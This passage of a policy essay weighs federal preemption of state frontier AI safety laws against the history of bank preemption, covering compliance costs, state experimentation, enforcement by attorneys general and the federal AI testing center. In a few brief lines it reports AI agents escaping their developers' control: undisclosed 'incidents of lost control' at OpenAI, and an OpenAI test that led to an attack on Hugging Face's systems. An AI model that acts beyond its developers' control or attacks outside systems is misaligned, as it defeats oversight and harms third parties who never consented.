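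Preemption also gave banks little certainty about which state laws they had to follow. Banks told the OCC in 2004 that they sometimes obeyed state laws they believed were preempted, to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. In 2026 the OCC justified its ruling on escrow interest by citing "substantial uncertainty" and a split among the appeals courts. It added that the litigation had made National Bank Act preemption in general harder to assess.

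Thirty years after the Supreme Court drew the boundary of preemption in *Barnett*, the dispute over it continues outside the courts. In June, Dugan (2026) warned in *The national bank charter is under assault across the country* that states' challenges to preemption could make the dual banking system crumble. Milhorn (2026) replied for the state supervisors in *The national bank charter is under assault?* that the charter was thriving and that the OCC was defending it aggressively.

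Much of this litigation arose because the word "significantly" in the Barnett standard is vague. Preemption can provide more certainty than it did in banking if Congress writes a precise clause, but the FRONTIER Act's clause on "new substantive obligations" is also vague.

### One model sold in every state

A mortgage is tied to a house in one state, so a lender can use one contract in Georgia and another in Florida. An AI company usually trains a frontier model once and sells access to it everywhere. The company can vary some features by location, such as the notice a chatbot shows users. But it cannot protect a model from theft only in New York, or test it for dangerous capabilities only for Californians. If a large state regulates how companies build frontier models, people in every state will use models built under its rules.

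The strictest large state is likely to set the terms for AI development nationwide, since few developers could afford to give up California's customers. This strengthens the case for a national rule, because voters in Ohio have no say in what California's legislature decides. Minnesotans in *Marquette* likewise had no vote in the states whose loose interest-rate laws governed the credit cards offered to them by mail. In that case, the most permissive states ended up setting the terms of the national credit card market.

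Dugan valued the dual banking system partly because a state could try a new rule on its own banks without imposing it on the rest of the country. Congress could then adopt the rule nationally if it worked. But when a state tries a new rule on frontier AI development, the rule affects the whole industry. The Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law suggests that such effects outside the state are often constitutional, but they are still a reason for Congress to set the rule itself.

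The same feature of AI weakens the complaint about fifty different rules. A company that builds one model can follow the strictest state's rule on each point and will usually satisfy the others, as it largely can with the three existing safety laws. For example, sending California an incident report by New York's earlier deadline costs a developer almost nothing. Following the strictest rule everywhere costs a bank much more. If one state limits late fees to $10 and the rest allow $30, a bank that charges $10 everywhere gives up $20 on every late payment in the other 49 states, or $2 million a year if it has 100,000 such payments.

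Opponents of state AI laws complain both that developers must follow many different sets of rules and that California makes policy for the whole country. The first complaint is weaker to the extent that the second is true, because developers would then have one set of rules to follow. Opponents can fairly reply that different states may be strictest on different points. California might determine how a developer protects whistleblowers, New York how fast it reports incidents, and Illinois how often it hires an auditor. Developers would then be following a combination of rules that no legislature had voted for.

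State laws could also contradict each other. Suppose one state required developers to publish the full results of tests of their models' hacking ability, and another prohibited publication because the results might help criminals. A developer selling the same model in both states could not comply with both laws by following the stricter one, and Congress would have to resolve the conflict. The three frontier safety laws do not conflict in this way, so for now the possibility supports giving Congress the power to resolve particular conflicts more strongly than it supports displacing all the state laws in advance.

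### How large the AI patchwork is

Advocates of preemption usually cite the number of state AI bills. OpenAI cited 1,000 in 2025, and O'Bagy, writing for the technology industry group TechNet, described "more than 1,000 state AI bills" as a chaotic patchwork. But most bills in any legislature fail, and failed bills impose no duties. The count also includes many bills unrelated to how companies develop frontier models.

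The number of laws in force is much smaller. Only three states have enacted frontier safety laws. By comparison, Whalen cites a Standard & Poor's count of 34 states with anti-predatory-lending laws in May 2004, and those laws differed in which loans they covered and what they prohibited. Laws on the use of AI are more numerous. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws of various kinds in 2025. Late that year, the R Street Institute argued that several more major state bills had passed and that more would follow if Congress did nothing. It was right about frontier safety, since New York and Illinois both acted afterward, but they mostly copied existing text, so their laws added few differences between states.

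There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what the state AI laws cost companies. The New York and Illinois safety laws do not take effect until January 2027, so developers have little experience of following all three. An estimate would need to separate the cost of the safety duties from the added cost of complying with each state's law. To use invented figures, suppose a developer spends $4 million a year on a safety framework and an auditor, plus $100,000 on registration and forms for each state. Compliance would cost $4.3 million with three states and $9 million with fifty. Replacing the three state laws with a single federal law that imposed the same duties would save the developer $200,000, and the remaining $4.1 million would be the cost of the duties themselves.

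If fifty states passed such laws, the saving would rise to $4.9 million, or about 1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Real costs could be higher, especially if states required different audits. But the example shows why developers' total compliance spending would be a poor measure of the harm a patchwork does.

The argument about start-ups, which the banking evidence supports best, applies poorly to the frontier safety laws, because most of their duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California had raised its bill's threshold to that level from $100 million. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of OpenAI's letter by nomadsvagabonds, points out that this change made several of the company's arguments about regulatory burden obsolete. Differing state laws could be a real problem for a small company that sells hiring software in twenty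 states, but the FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing for that company, because it leaves most laws on the use of AI in place. Its preemption clause would mainly help large developers, which can most easily afford to comply.

### Uniformity, ceilings and empty fields

Uniformity does not determine how much protection people get. Rules would be uniform if every state and Congress required a yearly audit, or if none of them required anything. A person can want a national rule for AI and still think states should be free to exceed it, or that their laws should stay in force until Congress writes one.

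People arguing over banking often conflated these positions. In 2009, Dugan argued that states would not need to add their own rules because he expected a new consumer agency to write strong federal ones. But the OCC had displaced state lending laws five years earlier, when no comparable federal rules existed. He came close to conceding that federal rules were lacking in April 2010, when he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the government should set minimum underwriting standards for every mortgage lender, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Testifies Before the FCIC* (2010).

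Phil Angelides, who chaired the commission, told the federal regulators, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands." Dugan answered that preemption had not caused weak lending standards in the states, Medill (2010) reported. He had a good point about independent lenders, which the states were always free to regulate, but it does not address Angelides's charge about national banks. Americans for Financial Reform (2010), an advocacy coalition, went further, saying that no federal laws had replaced the state laws the OCC preempted. That overstates the gap, because the 1994 act and the OCC's own standards did apply, though they were much weaker than the better state laws.

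Some AI proposals would have left a larger gap. The ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their laws but created no federal duties. In his executive order, Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a rule that would be light as well as uniform, and told his officials to act against state laws until Congress adopted it. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, criticized the administration for initially proposing to penalize states "without any federal substitute". Dugan's 2009 argument does not support removing state rules this way, before anyone knows what will replace them.

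The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want federal duties as well as preemption. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that someone would govern AI in any case, and that Congress had to choose whether to build a clear national framework. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also called for a federal framework but warned Congress not to let the fight over preemption derail it. Congress could pass the federal duties first and decide later whether state laws were causing enough trouble to justify displacing them.

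A federal floor alone would give every American the same minimum protection, including people in the 47 states without a frontier safety law. A ceiling would also save some paperwork, but because developers sell one model everywhere, the ceiling's main effect would be to stop a large state from raising the standard for the whole country. Supporters of a ceiling therefore have to show that Congress would choose a better standard than the strictest large state and would revise it as the technology changed, and the savings on paperwork have little bearing on either point.

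## What states add as rule-makers and enforcers

If Congress put a ceiling on frontier AI rules, states could no longer try stricter ones, and state attorneys general could enforce only what Congress left them. How much the country would lose depends on whether anyone learns from the states' experiments and how well federal officials would enforce the law alone.

### States as laboratories

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make or sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Politicians have called the states "laboratories of democracy" ever since.

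The argument works only if states adopt different rules, people can see and compare the results, and legislators are free to copy a rule that works or repair one that doesn't. Brandeis also assumed that a failed experiment would hurt mainly the state that tried it.

Mortgage lending met these conditions fairly well. A house stands in one state, so researchers could compare loans on either side of a border. Bagley argued that the OCC should not have preempted state laws against predatory lending, partly because they did not "generate spillover effects". Georgia fixed its law within five months, and New Jersey avoided Georgia's mistake.

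But Georgia quickly learned only the drawbacks of its law, because the rating agencies announced them. Evidence of the benefits took years, and White and colleagues published their results only in 2011, long after the subprime market had collapsed. When the OCC exempted national banks from these laws in 2004, nobody had good evidence on whether the laws prevented foreclosures.

### One model and no comparison group

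Brandeis's argument fits frontier AI less well because developers cannot train a separate model for each state, as Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, pointed out in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). An essay in Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, contrasts this with California's pork law. A farmer can build new pens for the pigs he sells to Californians, but training a second frontier model "is a billion dollar undertaking".

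If California's law made models safer, they would become safer in Ohio too, so a researcher could not measure the improvement by comparing the two states. Researchers can still compare how well the states' disclosure and audit rules work as regulatory tools.

| Difference between the state laws | What officials could learn from it | What would blur the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only Illinois requires a yearly audit | Whether auditors find broken promises that developers had not disclosed | Illinois audits every large developer, so no similar company goes without |
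| New York wants incident reports within 72 hours, California within 15 days | Whether early reports are accurate enough to act on | Developers may send both states the same report |
| Only California's act lets employees sue over retaliation | Whether employees raise more warnings | Many frontier developers have their main offices in California |

Illinois's audits are the most promising of these trials, because developers must publish a summary and a redacted report. Outsiders will learn much less from incident reports, since California keeps them confidential.

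*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the states are already serving as laboratories for AI rules. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. California's legislature added outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. New York also dropped outside evaluations, but Illinois kept its audit. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that resembled industry practice became law.

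That is useful information about what legislatures will pass, but not about safety, because SB 1047 never took effect and nobody found out whether its shutdown rule would have worked. Congress has started borrowing from the states anyway. The FRONTIER Act, introduced 17 days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, includes a yearly audit very similar to the one in the Illinois law. If the bill became law before 2028, Congress would have adopted the audit and ended Illinois's trial of it before the first auditor reported.

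Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* credits states with "speed and locality". Locality matters little for a model sold everywhere, but the states have acted faster. By July 2026, three had enacted frontier safety laws and Congress had enacted none. An essay on the legal website Lawfare warns that acting early can do lasting damage, for instance by entrenching the companies best able to comply. That is a good reason to be wary of a licensing system, but a weaker objection to the state safety laws, which a legislature can repeal and which place most of their duties on the largest companies.

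### Why the number of enforcers matters

*State Courts and the Presumption Against Banking Preemption* (Roscoe, 2011) defends state authority over banks partly because of agency capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If a company captures its only regulator, no other regulator is left to check it. An opinion article in American Banker, *OCC again overreaches on preemption law*, accuses the OCC of cutting off the states while "not as heavily policing the banks' bad behavior itself".

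A company is less likely to get away with a violation when more enforcers can pursue it. If each enforcer has a 20 percent chance of pursuing a given violation and decides independently, a company facing one enforcer escapes 80 percent of the time. With three enforcers, the number of states that have frontier safety laws, it escapes about half the time. With ten, it escapes about 11 percent of the time.

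In practice, enforcers do not act independently. They read the same news and meet the same lobbyists, and each may wait for another to pay for the lawsuit. Having more enforcers also means more bad lawsuits. If each of fifty attorneys general independently had a 5 percent chance of bringing an unfounded case against a developer in a given year, the developer would have a 92 percent chance of facing at least one that year. That is a serious risk when one court order could change a product used in every state.

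Chopra and Frotman (2025) make the fullest comparison between banking and AI on this point in *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool*, which they wrote while running the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They studied section 1042 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets states enforce federal consumer finance law, and suggested that Congress could use the same arrangement for AI.

One example comes from Michigan, where courts had read the state's consumer protection law to exempt consumer lending. The attorney general instead sued an online lender under federal law for charging interest of 388 to 1,505 percent, and the lender agreed to collect no more than the principal from borrowers. Shared federal claims also simplify joint cases. States suing under one federal law can reach one settlement before one judge, whereas each state in the Ameriquest settlement had to file its own action.

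Chopra and Frotman found that all fifty states had taken part in such cases, but counted only about fifty cases in more than a decade, or roughly four a year. The Bureau brought about 350. States were therefore more of a backup than regular enforcers, though their role became much more valuable in 2025, when the Bureau largely stopped working.

Dodd-Frank combined state enforcement with federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would allow a weaker form of state enforcement and bar states from going beyond the federal standards. Because a federal lawsuit would halt a state's case over the same violation, a Justice Department friendly to a developer could file first and settle for a small sum.

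Other groups have connected the two fields more loosely. Americans for Financial Reform's *Oppose any provision that would impose a moratorium* (2025) calls states "first responders to new technologies" and warns about biased credit-scoring software. The coalition criticized bank preemption in 2010 but did not mention that history in this paper.

### What attorneys general have done about AI

A bipartisan group of attorneys general opposed the ten-year moratorium while it was still in the House budget bill, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. When Republicans tried again that November, 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to congressional leaders through the National Association of Attorneys General. The group, which included Republicans from Idaho, Louisiana and Tennessee,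 argued that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new dangers.

The association's summary of the letter lists state laws on deepfakes, deceiving voters, rent-setting software, spam calls and chatbot disclosures, but does not mention safety duties for frontier developers. The letter is strong evidence that officials in both parties oppose a general ban on state AI laws. It is much weaker evidence of their views on a narrow bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most of the listed laws alone.

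Many Republican attorneys general want light regulation of AI and also want to keep their own power to sue. In August 2024, fifteen of them wrote to the Treasury about AI in finance (Tennessee Attorney General, 2024). They warned against heavy rules that would protect established companies from competition. They also asked the Treasury not to preempt state consumer protection laws, which they said already cover a bank that deceives customers through a chatbot.

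States have begun to use such laws. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over claims that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. In 2025 Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million, partly over AI models that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is much more ambitious.

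If California's account in that lawsuit is right, its investigators learned by subpoena of more than fifty incidents of lost control that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public. New York's attorney general could not subpoena national banks on his own authority, even after he won in *Cuomo*.

However, general consumer law is most useful when a company has misled someone or already caused harm, and a developer that makes no promises about safety is harder to accuse of misleading anyone. Laws like SB 53 help fill this gap by making large developers publish commitments.

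It is hard to tell how many technical specialists the attorneys general employ, but they can run large cases against technology companies. The Tennessee letter cites the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 and a 2024 antitrust ruling that states and the Justice Department won against Google. New York has a new unit for the RAISE Act, and the law firm Steptoe's *State oversight the next frontier for consumer protection* notes that the state has hired former federal staff, although their experience is not necessarily in AI.

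### The federal testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is the main federal body for testing frontier models. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to CSIS, the center has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. No state has comparable access. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot fine a developer that refuses to take part.

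Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, enough for 40 employees at $250,000 each. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center may hire.

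The center lost two directors between April and July. The administration hired and fired the first within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of its parent agency has run the center since. By August the center had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

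In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from its AI testing center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politics might now influence the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

The federal government can act forcefully when it wants to. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop noncitizens from using two Anthropic models, which no state could have done. But relying on it alone is risky because a few personnel decisions in Washington can quickly change the amount of oversight. California's attorney general is elected separately and can investigate without the White House's permission.

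### How developers can influence their overseers

The OCC's critics blamed its leniency partly on its reliance on fees from banks that could switch to another regulator. AI developers have no charter to switch, and Congress pays for the federal center. New York and Illinois charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering their laws, but fees encourage leniency mainly when the company paying them can leave. A developer that moves its headquarters from New York to Texas is still subject to New York's law if it serves New Yorkers.

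Developers can choose their auditors, which is the closest thing in AI to a bank's choice of charter. Illinois has rules on auditors' independence, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The yearly federal audit would have the same weakness. A government office could reduce it by assigning auditors to developers.

A center that can test models only with the developers' permission also depends on them for access, and may hesitate to embarrass them. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the center publishes nothing, so outsiders could hardly tell. The OCC's supervision of banks was hard to judge because it was also private.

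Large AI companies and their trade groups asked the White House for preemption and then lobbied for the moratorium, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the liberal Center for American Progress. Alvarez adds that technology companies had often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. Asking for preemption does not prove capture, and Alvarez acknowledges that some small AI companies asked for it too.

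State legislatures are open to the same pressure. CSIS notes that California and New York dropped their outside-evaluation requirements amid industry opposition, and that a handful of companies advised legislators almost everywhere. California also has a financial reason to please AI developers, since many of them employ people and pay taxes there, much as South Dakota did with Citibank.

But the industry had to win the argument over audits in each state, and it lost in Illinois. Because the largest developers serve customers in every state, losing there was enough to subject them all to an audit requirement. If Congress set a ceiling on state rules, the industry could avoid such a requirement by winning only in Washington.

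### Expertise, large states and rare disasters

Much of the work under the state laws is checking whether a developer published a framework, followed it and reported incidents on time. Lawyers can do most of that with documents and a few hired experts. The objection that states lack expertise is still partly right, because fifty state offices could not all hire specialists in biological weapons, and federal officials have classified information that states do not.

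States can also bring in expertise when they write laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) from outside experts. One of them, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, also helped lead work on the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

Frazier objects that a few large states would govern everyone else. He quotes the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who said it would help keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world safe". He takes this as an admission that New York wants to regulate people who cannot vote there. The Supreme Court's pork decision makes his constitutional argument hard to make, but his complaint about democratic representation is fair. Congress can answer it by writing a national rule.

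He suggests that private companies may be better laboratories than states, perhaps under flexible rules that require them to share information. But companies' experiments can also harm people who had no say in them. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on its systems.

The hardest objection is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a state law cuts it in half. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90 percent to 95 percent, so a legislator who saw ten years without a catastrophe would learn almost nothing about whether the law worked.

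Smaller failures happen more often. If developers lost control of agents 80 times a year and a new rule cut that to 40, the change would be visible quickly. Such counts can mislead, because a stricter reporting rule may raise reported incidents even as actual incidents fall. They are also useful only if the small failures share causes with the large ones.

The state laws are poorly designed for this kind of learning because they generally exclude loss-of-control incidents in which no one is hurt. California could adopt the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, unless Congress had already preempted the state's reporting law.
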